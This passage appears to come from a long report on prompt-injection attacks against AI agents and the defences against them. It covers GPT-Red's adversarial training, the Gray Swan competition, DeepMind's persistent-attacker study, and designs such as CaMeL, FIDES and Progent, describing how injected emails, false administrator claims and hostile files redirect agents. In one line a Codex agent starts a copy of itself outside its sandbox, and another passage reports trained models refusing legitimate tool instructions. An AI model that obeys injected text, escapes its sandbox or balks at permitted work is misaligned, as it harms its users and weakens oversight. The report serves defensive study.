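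The results depend heavily on the training examples. A model trained on a small set of attacks can learn to recognise their wording and still fall for a new one, as a filter can. Google trained Gemini 2.5 against injection, and Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) called it the company's most secure model family to date. In one email test, an automated attacker that revised its attempts still succeeded 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, down from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0, according to SecurityWeek.

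### How GPT-Red supplies the examples

People can write good training attacks, but not in the numbers that developers need. OpenAI was therefore using reinforcement learning to find attacks on its Atlas browser agent by December 2025, as it explained in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). The following July, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, described a much larger effort. GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, and it learned by playing against them:

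1. The software picks an ordinary task and a place where an outsider could plausibly have put some text, such as the body of an email.
2. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as leaking simulated private data. It writes an attack, tries it on the defending model and revises it.
3. The software rejects any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something an outsider couldn't reach.
4. The defender continues its task with the final attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the task.
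5. Training updates both models, and the next round begins.

As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find attacks they haven't learned to resist, and these become harder training examples. OpenAI's researchers used many defenders because, with only one, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow range of tricks. Training GPT-Red took roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally.

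OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. To check that the model had learned more than the examples, the researchers trained it on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back whole groups of tasks from training, including all agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best one, so the training carried over to unfamiliar work, though not completely. The researchers had chosen some of these attacks because they worked well on other models, so the results don't predict how often an ordinary injection would succeed.

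GPT-Red also attacked a working agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order another item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel a customer's order. The agent had accepted GPT-Red's false claim to be an administrator. Ordinary code that checks who may change prices could have refused the price changes without judging how convincing the claim was.

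The rules of the game exclude some of the attacks described in earlier sections. GPT-Red may edit a web page or a downloaded report, but not a user's AGENTS.md, because OpenAI treats that file as privileged. This is sensible for a project the user controls, but in Forever's case the hostile text was in an AGENTS.md, so a model that had learned to distrust web pages would still have had reason to trust that text. Wallace and colleagues also write that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images or develop over several messages.

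### The Gray Swan competition

The best public comparison of models comes from a competition run by the security company Gray Swan in late 2025, with support from government institutes and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 464 participants made about 272,000 injection attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

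Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent a normal task and let the attacker write one piece of the outside content the agent would read. In one, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent mail, and the attacker tried to make it mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave that message out of its summary. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and also gave the user an answer that didn't reveal it. This test is demanding, and it is realistic because few users read an agent's full record of tool calls.

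Attacks succeeded in between 0.5% of attempts, against Claude Opus 4.5, and 8.5%, against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company could therefore make successful attacks much rarer by choosing a different model. The models' scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with attack success rates, and the correlation could have been due to chance, so the researchers attribute most of the variation to each developer's training rather than to general ability.

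Even when few individual attempts succeeded, many scenarios were still vulnerable. Attackers succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The participants had advantages that a stranger emailing a company would lack. They saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. On the other hand, each attack had only one turn to work, and most participants were probably less skilled than a professional criminal. (Most of the models also ran with their extended reasoning switched off. In a later test, Kimi K2 resisted slightly more attacks with it on.)

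#### Attacks carried over to newer models

Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Success rates ranged from 2.5% on Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 transferred best, succeeding on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest.

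The success rate of the replayed attacks fell from 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by autumn 2026, attacks carried over from the competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks that OpenAI replayed, except one that the scoring software had wrongly counted as a success.

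This is a large improvement, and it makes old attacks much less useful to criminals. But replayed attacks are fixed, so this test has the same weakness that *The Attacker Moves Second* exposed in tests of filters. Gray Swan also gave participating developers the attacks on their own models to help with their research. A model trained on those attacks would naturally do well when tested on them again.

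OpenAI's tests show that a model can resist known attacks and still fall for new ones. On a copy of the competition's scenarios, GPT-Red found a working attack against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for people, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. GPT-5.6 had resisted every human attack in the collection, but just under 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against it in the same scenarios worked.

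### When resistance makes an agent less useful

A model could avoid injection by ignoring every instruction in a tool's output, but it would be a poor assistant. Websites and software often give instructions that the user wants the agent to follow, such as entering a code sent to the user's inbox.

Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) found in *RAISED* that two common kinds of injection training make models less likely to act on legitimate instructions in tool output. In their example, a user asks an agent to change a password on its own. The original model finds the verification code with its tools and finishes the job, while the trained model stops and asks the user for the code. The researchers attribute this to training that repeatedly penalises the model for following hostile instructions in tool output but gives it much less practice at following legitimate ones, so it learns to read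 tool output without acting on it.

RAISED trains a student model using a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher. The teacher completes a task with no attack present. The student then sees the same task, sometimes with an injection added, and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. If this works perfectly, the attack makes no difference to the student's behaviour. The training tasks include many in which the agent must follow a tool's legitimate directions.

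On a Gemma model in AgentDojo, RAISED cut the success rate of attacks from 39.5% to 1.0%. The model completed 80.5% of its tasks while under attack, up from 64.0%, and its completion rate with no attack fell by one percentage point. An earlier method, SecAlign++, gave the same protection but lowered that rate by seven points. On 500 ordinary questions, two standard training objectives shifted the model's word probabilities about 30 to 55 times as far from the original as RAISED's objective did, although this doesn't prove that the shift caused the unfinished tasks.

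RAISED appears to reduce the cost of training, but the 1.0% figure applies only to fixed attacks. The researchers didn't have anyone revise an attack to get past the trained model.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 became more resistant to injected instructions without losing general ability or refusing more legitimate requests. Rewarding the defender for finishing its task should help prevent unnecessary refusals, since a model that stopped working would receive no reward. A company can check its own agents for such refusals by giving them ordinary tasks that depend on instructions from a website or another tool.

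### Google DeepMind's persistent attacker

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to know whether scores below 1% meant the problem was nearly solved. They built 100 artificial scenarios in which an agent has tools for two unrelated jobs. In one, the user wants to book a tutoring session, and the agent also has a tool for recording health measurements. The attacker controls part of the booking system's reply and tries to make the agent record a particular blood pressure and heart rate. An attack counted as successful if the agent's next step was the single unrelated tool call the attacker wanted, with almost exactly the right details.

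The attacker was a group of AI agents that had up to 320 tries per scenario and could revise their attempts. The researchers ran the test with different models as attacker and defender. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the defender resisted every attempt.

| Defending model | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 tries |
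|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack from the Flash models, but some attacks succeeded when the attacker was as capable as Argon itself. The same change of attacker cut the resistance of Gemini 3.8 Flash from 73% to 34%. Any resistance score will therefore become outdated, because next year's attackers will have better models.

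The last three models in the table are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Each resisted the strongest attacker in only 1% of scenarios at the full budget, despite doing well on general tests of ability. Companies often choose such models to keep their data in-house, but on this evidence they should be especially careful about what agents built on them can do.

Open-weight models were also much weaker as attackers. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each failed against Gemini 4 Argon in about 97% of scenarios after 150 tries. This matters because outsiders can't easily use the best attacker. The researchers ran it without Google's safety classifiers, but the public product might refuse to help. For now, this gives the developers of the strongest models some advantage, which will shrink as open-weight models improve.

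Small differences in the table mean little because there were only 100 scenarios, and the paper gives both 11% and 17% for what appears to be the same pairing, Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking Gemini 3.6 Flash. The gap between 100% and 66% is much too large to dismiss for these reasons.

Hiding the defender's reasoning from the attacker helped a little. When Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all scenarios if its reasoning was hidden and in 92% if it was visible. Radware's researchers had similarly used ChatGPT's displayed reasoning when they developed ShadowLeak.

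#### What the experiment leaves out

The main tests covered only the Gemini models, without the other defences that Google combines with model training in Workspace and the Gemini app. Those defences might have stopped some of the attacks or exposed the attacker after a few failures.

The researchers ran a small test on Gemini 3.6 Flash with the protections of Google's cloud service switched on. With GLM-5.3 as the attacker, they succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 tries. That rate is much lower than in the main experiment, but the scenarios, the attacker and the number of tries were also different, so the test doesn't show how much the protections contributed.

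Most of the goals were also harmless, such as getting an agent to record a false heart rate. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals deliberately, to separate a model's ability to ignore injected instructions from its ability to recognise harm. A model told to send a password to a stranger might refuse only because it recognises the harm. They argue that several harmless-looking steps can add up to an attack.

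Their choice makes the experiment a good test of the instruction hierarchy, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how often data theft would succeed. Still, a model can't always rely on recognising harm. Marking an email as read looks as harmless as recording a heart rate, but in the Gray Swan scenario it made the user miss a contract deadline.

### What repeated attempts add

As with filters, small chances add up when an attacker keeps trying. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition succeeded 0.5% of the time. At that rate, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after 139 independent attempts, and about a 63% chance after 200 (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). Reducing the rate to 0.05% would cut the chance over 200 attempts to about 10%, so training that lowers an already low rate is still worthwhile.

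Real attempts aren't independent, partly because some situations are much harder to exploit than others. In an extreme case, an average success rate of 0.5% could mean that every attack works in one scenario out of 200 and none works in the rest, so retrying wouldn't help the attacker.

The competition falls somewhere between these cases. Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attempts, an average of roughly 324 for each of the 37 scenarios. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success and participants had spread their attempts evenly, they would have broken about 80% of the scenarios, but they broke 35%.

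A test of Claude Opus 4.6 shows the same effect. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on an agent using a graphical interface worked 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, ten would give an 86% chance of at least one success. The measured figure after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, so in some cases every attempt evidently failed. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked.

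An attacker who learns from failures can lower these resistance rates. Gemini 4 Argon resisted its strongest attacker in 87% of scenarios after 150 tries. If later tries had been no better than earlier ones, and all the scenarios equally difficult, it should have resisted in about 74% after 320 tries, but it resisted in only 66%. With only 100 scenarios, some of that gap could be chance, but there was no sign that the attacker's later tries were becoming less effective.

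Detection can also end a series of attempts early. For example, if each attempt has a 0.5% chance of working, and each failure has a 2% chance of alerting someone who then blocks the attacker for good, the attacker's overall chance of success is at most about 20%, however many attempts they make. A company that logs suspicious content and failed tool calls, and acts on the logs, can therefore benefit a lot from detection even if it misses 98% of failures.

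This works only if someone can see the failures. If an attacker practises on an ordinary account with the same AI service, the service's operator might notice, but the target company won't. For a company that receives only the final email, the chance of stopping that one attempt matters more than any calculation about 200 attempts.

### Developers' own scores

Developers now publish injection results with most major releases, but they measure different things:

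| Model | Published result | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 17.8% success after one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, without safeguards | Repeated attacks on an agent using a graphical interface |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | The lowest success rate yet on a Gray Swan benchmark | An outside company's set of injection tests |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 0.05% failure | Direct injections written by GPT-Red |
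| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | 99.99% resistance to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect | OpenAI's own tests |
| Recent Gemini models, October 2026 | Below 1% success | Attacks carried over from the Gray Swan competition |

Anthropic reports the Mythos 5 result and says the model's resistance to attacks on agents is broadly similar to that of its recent predecessors. The GPT-6 Sol figures come from Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol.

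Models often score best against direct injection, where the attacker is the user. GPT-6 Sol scored lower against indirect injection, and Cross notes that this score matters more for agents that read outside content. It implies that nearly 3% of indirect attacks succeeded, about 290 times the rate for direct ones. The true rate may be lower, because OpenAI has acknowledged that scoring mistakes can keep any model from reaching 100% on some of its tests. GPT-5.6 showed a similar gap, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

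Gemini's "below 1%" isn't directly comparable with GPT-6 Sol's 2.87%, because Google replayed old attacks, while OpenAI's tests may have used newer or stronger ones. The number of attempts matters just as much. Opus 4.6 would look more than four times as vulnerable if Anthropic had published only the result after 200 attempts, and somewhat safer if it had published only the results with safeguards on. Anthropic reported all of these results, which is much more useful to a buyer than a single percentage.

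Results for GPT-5.6 vary widely between tests. It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections and on just under 4% of GPT-Red's attempts in the copied competition scenarios. When Trajectory Labs tested it in Codex without automatic review, attacks succeeded almost a fifth of the time. The attacks, the tasks and the software around the model differed, so these figures are compatible, but each could be used for marketing.

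A fair ranking would require testing every model on the same scenarios, with the same attacker and number of attempts, then repeating the test with each product's normal protections switched on. The Gray Swan competition met much of that standard, but the models it ranked are now about a year old. Its organisers plan new rounds every quarter with new scenarios, so that developers can't do well just by having seen the previous ones.

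## Designs that limit what a hijacked agent can do

Even Google's most resistant model followed injected instructions in about a third of scenarios when a capable attacker kept trying. Some researchers therefore assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and they use ordinary software around the model to limit the damage. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* offers the rule of thumb that anything an agent can do for its user, it could also do by mistake or for an attacker.

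In these designs, the software around the agent applies fixed rules to each tool call. In tests, the designs stopped nearly all attacks, but they also kept agents from finishing many ordinary tasks. Agents using the best-known design finished none of the tasks in which the steps depended on what the agent read along the way.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL builds on a proposal Willison made in 2023 to divide an agent's work between two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted content but has no tools. The privileged model never reads the quarantined model's answers. It refers to them by placeholder names, as a form letter refers to "customer address", and the software fills in the text later.

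In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues pointed out that hostile text can still change a value used in the steps of a task, even though it can't change the steps themselves. If a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, using the address in some meeting notes, text in the notes can get the quarantined model to return an attacker's address instead.

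Their own system keeps the two models and adds a program that tracks each value. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the design, describe how it works:

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and the available tools. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of the Python language.
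2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When a step involves untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it. A value that depends on another inherits its tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. It can allow the call, refuse it or ask the user.

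### A reminder for Bob

Suppose Priya, the bookkeeper, makes the request in Willison's example, asking an assistant to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model writes a plan to fetch the email, have the quarantined model find Bob's address in it, and send a reminder to that address. The wording of the reminder comes from Priya's request.

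Suppose the last email is from a stranger and tells the assistant to forward the payroll file. The email may hijack the quarantined model, but that model has no tools, and the plan requires its answer to be an email address. The plan also has no step that opens the payroll file, so the attack fails even if nothing detects it.

A cleverer stranger might claim that his own address is Bob's. The quarantined model returns the false address, and the interpreter tags it as from an untrusted email. The policy allows mail only to trusted recipients, so the assistant asks Priya whether to send the reminder to an address she has never used. If she approves without looking, the stranger learns that there is a meeting tomorrow. This is a much smaller loss than the payroll file, but preventing it still depends on Priya reading the prompt.

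### What CaMeL costs

The paper on CaMeL reports results from AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that researchers also used to test filters. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks of the kind CaMeL was built to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, so each task costs more to run.

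The design may also improve privacy. Willison notes that the quarantined model can be smaller, because extracting an address is easier than writing a plan. It could run on the user's own computer, so the company that supplies the privileged model would never receive the user's emails.

CaMeL's designers showed that it could leak information through side channels, in which an outsider infers something private from the agent's visible behaviour. For example, if an agent contacts a website only when a private document contains a certain word, the visit reveals that the word is there. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which uses a mathematical model to study how information moves through agents, reports further gaps and finds that some kinds of task require softer defences.

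### FIDES and labels on data

Microsoft's FIDES also keeps untrusted text away from the planning model, but the planner chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole plan in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two labels for each piece of data. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label records who may read it.

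When the software combines data, it applies the stricter label. Anything partly based on an untrusted email is untrusted, and only people who can read both of two documents can read a summary of them. For example, if A, B and C can read one document and B, C and D can read the other, only B and C can read the summary.

FIDES can enforce two rules. An agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. It may send data only to people the data's label allows to read it. Companies can apply either rule or both to each tool.

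If the planner needs to know what an untrusted email contains, it can either read the text and accept tighter restrictions for the rest of the task, or ask the quarantined model a question with a restricted answer. Suppose Priya wants the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to her calendar. The planner can ask whether there is a request and accept only yes or no, which is too little text to contain an instruction. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details and the software passes them to the calendar without showing them to the planner. A stranger could still put a false meeting in the calendar, but couldn't make the assistant email a file.

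#### How FIDES performed

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in AgentDojo with a standard set of attacks. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either, after the researchers excluded cases that they considered harmless or wrongly scored. The checks therefore provided the complete protection. Hiding untrusted text mainly helped the agent get more work done under them, as these results for OpenAI's GPT-4o show:

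| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The figures are the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking. Microsoft emphasises that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more than an ordinary agent with the same checks. But the average across the four types of task fell from 84% with an unprotected agent to 50% with FIDES, which is the comparison a company making that switch would notice.

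Part of that loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes with hidden values. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Newer models would probably do better. But some tasks failed because the policy is designed to block them. Several banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so their labels couldn't miss one of those attacks. A company wouldn't have that advantage. They also left the restricted yes-or-no answers out of this test, so the results don't show how well that feature works.

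#### Fewer approvals

Microsoft's researchers have since argued that task completion alone is an unfair measure. Many working agents ask a person to approve consequential actions, and a benchmark that lets an unprotected agent act freely leaves out those interruptions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) counted these interruptions in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*.

With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed. FIDES needed about 19, because it asked only when an action broke the policy. A new version of FIDES called Prudentia, which tells the planner about the labels and policies, completed 59.1% of tasks without any approvals, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the ordinary agent.

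This is a good reply, given how quickly people stop reading approval prompts. However, the experiment assumed that people would reject harmful actions and tested no real users. Prudentia also lets a user declare a whole email trustworthy. If the email contains ten tasks, one approval can replace ten, but if it also contains a hidden instruction, that approval removes the protection from everything that follows. Kolluri and colleagues left the design of the approval screen to future work.

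### Progent and the June 2026 test

CaMeL and FIDES require developers to build an agent around a special interpreter or planner. Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues introduced in 2025, can check an existing agent's tool calls through a proxy. Its rules specify which tools the agent may use and with what arguments, so a rule could allow payments only to a particular account. Ordinary code enforces the rules, but a language model normally writes them from the user's request and can update them during the task.

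Progent's designers reported that it cut the attack success rate in AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested it independently on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They ran eight tasks of each type against all the relevant attacks and repeated the study three times. The adaptive attack tried to persuade the model that writes Progent's rules that the harmful action was a routine part of the job. The table gives the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal succeeded:

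| Type of task | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The attacks on the office tasks failed even without Progent, so those tasks don't test its effect. On the other tasks, Progent reduced the mean success rate of the standard attack from about 39% to 6%.

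The adaptive result is much weaker evidence. Narisetty and colleagues used one handwritten attack template, not an automated search like the one that defeated most filters within a few dozen tries. They suspect that wording aimed at the rule-writing model made the attack less persuasive to the agent. They also replaced GPT-4o, which Progent's designers had used to write the rules, with the same small Qwen model that ran the agent. They describe the result as consistent with such defences being harder to beat than filters, but not as proof. Their company, LaunchSafe, is building products on this kind of defence.

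Progent also made the agent slower and less useful. Task completion under standard attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

Narisetty and colleagues warn that the published results for CaMeL and FIDES also come mostly from fixed attacks. The concern is reasonable, but it applies to some parts of these systems more than others. An attacker who can only edit an email can't rewrite CaMeL's plan, however many times they try, because the model that writes the plan never reads the email. They have a better chance of finding a wrong label, a loose policy or a side channel, so these most need adaptive tests.

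### Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads

A fixed plan works when the request contains enough information to write one. But if Priya asks her assistant to deal with her inbox, the right steps depend on what people have sent her. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks required an agent to change its plan, so CaMeL's 77% on AgentDojo comes from a test that suits it well.

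Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks in which the agent always had to change its plan. Each task also contained a legitimate outside instruction that the agent needed to follow, such as a checkout page asking it to log in. They ran most defences with four models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives the range across those models:

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Test cases in which an attack succeeded |
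|---|---|---|
| None | 10–60% | 12–38% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 3–25% | 0–2% |
| DRIFT | 12–37% | 1–6% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55% | 9% |

CaMeL's perfect security score means little here because it completed no work. Progent made mistakes choosing permissions from a larger set of tools, and these accumulated until it blocked almost everything useful. DRIFT, which makes a plan but lets a checker approve changes to it, did somewhat better. Meta SecAlign is a Llama model trained to resist injection and doesn't use a fixed plan. It preserved more usefulness than the other defences in the table but also let more attacks through.

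The benchmark is deliberately difficult for planners, and most real workloads will include some predictable tasks. Its designers also told the agents not to ask for confirmation, which removes one way of handling difficult cases, though user approval wouldn't have supplied the steps that CaMeL failed to plan. The security scores are less informative because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, their attacks are weak against the newest models.

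One answer is to write plans with many more branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes two of CaMeL's designers, adapts the system for agents that click and type on a screen. Before the agent looks at anything, the planner prepares for possibilities such as a cookie notice or a login page. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than 4 in AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, the adapted system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

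That is much better than nothing, but still a large sacrifice for a company that already has a working agent. False content on the screen can also lead the agent down the wrong branch of the plan. The planner wrote every branch, but the agent may still end up on an attacker's website. Data policies are hard to apply here because the same click could open a page or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and using a second model as a check. Both methods can make mistakes, so neither provides the same guarantee as the fixed plan.

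### Harm without a forbidden tool call

These designs restrict what an agent does, so they do little to stop text that misleads a person. Costa and colleagues describe an email that causes the quarantined model to write an empty summary. The agent then sends that summary to the right person at the right time, and every check passes. A summary could also falsely report that a customer has new bank details, and the reader might then make the payment themselves. CaMeL's designers explicitly say that it is not meant to prevent such attacks.

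A company could require both the recipient and the contents of a message to be trusted. This would stop the false summary, but also every honest summary of outside mail. The same problem affects other permitted actions. If Priya often pays suppliers, a rule that allows payments to known suppliers won't prevent an unnecessary payment to one of them. Narisetty and colleagues plan to test attacks that use only tools the agent already has permission to use.

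Several other attacks fall outside these designs because the software treats their source as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues exclude hostile tool descriptions and instructions in the user's own prompt. A malicious skill from ClawHub, or an AGENTS.md file that the agent accepts as guidance, could therefore influence the plan before any check begins. These designs could protect against such files only if the software treated them as untrusted.

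Attackers can also exploit delegation between agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) shows that one CaMeL agent can include text from an untrusted source in its instructions to another, whose planner then treats that text as a trusted request. The proposed fix is to send instructions and data separately and keep the data's labels when the data moves between agents.

### Who writes the labels and policies

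CaMeL can identify exactly where each piece of data originated only if somebody has labelled the sources correctly, though the Frontier Model Forum's brief describes it as always able to do so. For example, if a user pastes a stranger's text into a request, the system will normally treat it as the user's own words.

Policies are also difficult to write and maintain. CaMeL's designers acknowledge this, and Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he still struggles with the permission system of Amazon's cloud service. Few office workers will do better at writing rules for an agent. A strict policy repeatedly blocks their work, so they may well ask for a looser one.

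The Frontier Model Forum suggests combining fixed controls with filters and other methods that estimate risk, because fixed controls alone may not strike the right balance between security and usefulness. This is sensible as long as the filter can't override the fixed controls. Costa and colleagues say a company could mark a document as trusted after a filter has checked it, but they warn against relying too heavily on the filter's decisions. An attacker who got past the filter would then get past the fixed controls too.

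### Early releases in 2026

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, a toolkit that other companies can use to build agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates it with an agent that sorts public bug reports. If the agent reads a hostile report and then opens a private file, FIDES stops it from publishing the file's contents in a comment. FIDES also stops the agent from changing files while an untrusted report is influencing it.

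Developers have to turn the feature on and label each source of data. If they forget to label a tool, FIDES treats its output as trusted and public. Microsoft is considering the opposite default, which would be safer because a forgotten label would cause an interruption rather than an unnoticed security gap. The current labels can also be too restrictive, since one untrusted item normally makes everything after it in the same run untrusted.

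Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on experimental labels for Copilot CLI, a coding agent, and for GitHub's MCP server. The labels are meant to prevent the leak that Willison described, in which an agent reads a public issue and exposes private code. Microsoft says Copilot CLI doesn't yet enforce policies for every GitHub tool or support labels from other MCP servers. A separate open-source gateway can add labels for some other servers, but it covers only the calls that go through it.

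Even a simple labelling scheme involves a lot of judgement. GitHub labels material from public repositories as untrusted and material from private ones as trusted. That is a practical starting point, but a private repository can contain text from outsiders, such as a customer's bug report or code copied from the internet.

The labels can also prevent leaks that involve no attacker. In one of Microsoft's examples, an agent reads a confidential sales preview and then drafts a reply to Marco, a colleague who isn't allowed to see the figures. Because the preview is now part of the agent's context, the label on the reply excludes Marco and the agent can't send it without approval. If Marco had been copied on the preview, the agent could have replied without asking.

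### Official advice on permissions and sandboxes

On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies released guidance advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls it the first cybersecurity guidance from the Five Eyes countries specifically about AI agents. The agencies also advise never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, according to *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026).

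The Frontier Model Forum's brief followed in June and was more flexible. It also recommends least privilege and sandboxes, but advises companies to weigh them against usefulness. It suggests, for example, a "logged out" mode in which the agent browses without the user's credentials. A hijacked agent in that mode can still visit a hostile website, but it can't use the accounts the user is normally logged in to.

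Least privilege is easiest to apply when an agent has one narrow job, such as summarising mail, because the company can choose its tools once. The Forum lists "adaptive least privilege" for agents with varied work as an open research question. The agent would receive each permission when a task needs it and lose it right after. Progent is an early attempt at this, and the drop in completed tasks shows how hard it is to predict which permissions a task will need.

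Unlike all three designs, a sandbox imposes restrictions that don't depend on what the user asked for or where any data came from. It can therefore limit the damage from a malicious package or an ordinary mistake by the model, neither of which CaMeL was built to handle. But a sandbox that allows access to a mail service can't check whether a particular email should go to Bob or a stranger. CaMeL's labels help with that decision, so a company whose agent handles sensitive mail would benefit from both.

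For coding agents, a sandbox is currently the more practical starting point, because their steps change constantly and a strict plan would interrupt too much of the work. The sandbox has to stop the agent from starting a copy of itself outside, as Codex did in Forever's test. Label-based designs better suit repetitive jobs such as sorting fault reports, where a developer can list the data sources and allowed actions in advance.

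The six agencies' advice remains the safest for a company that can't describe an agent's job that precisely. It is less useful to a company that has already decided to let an agent read customers' mail and act on it. For that company, even an experimental policy check is better than relying on the model alone, provided the policy blocks any action it doesn't explicitly allow and the company first tests the check on its own work.
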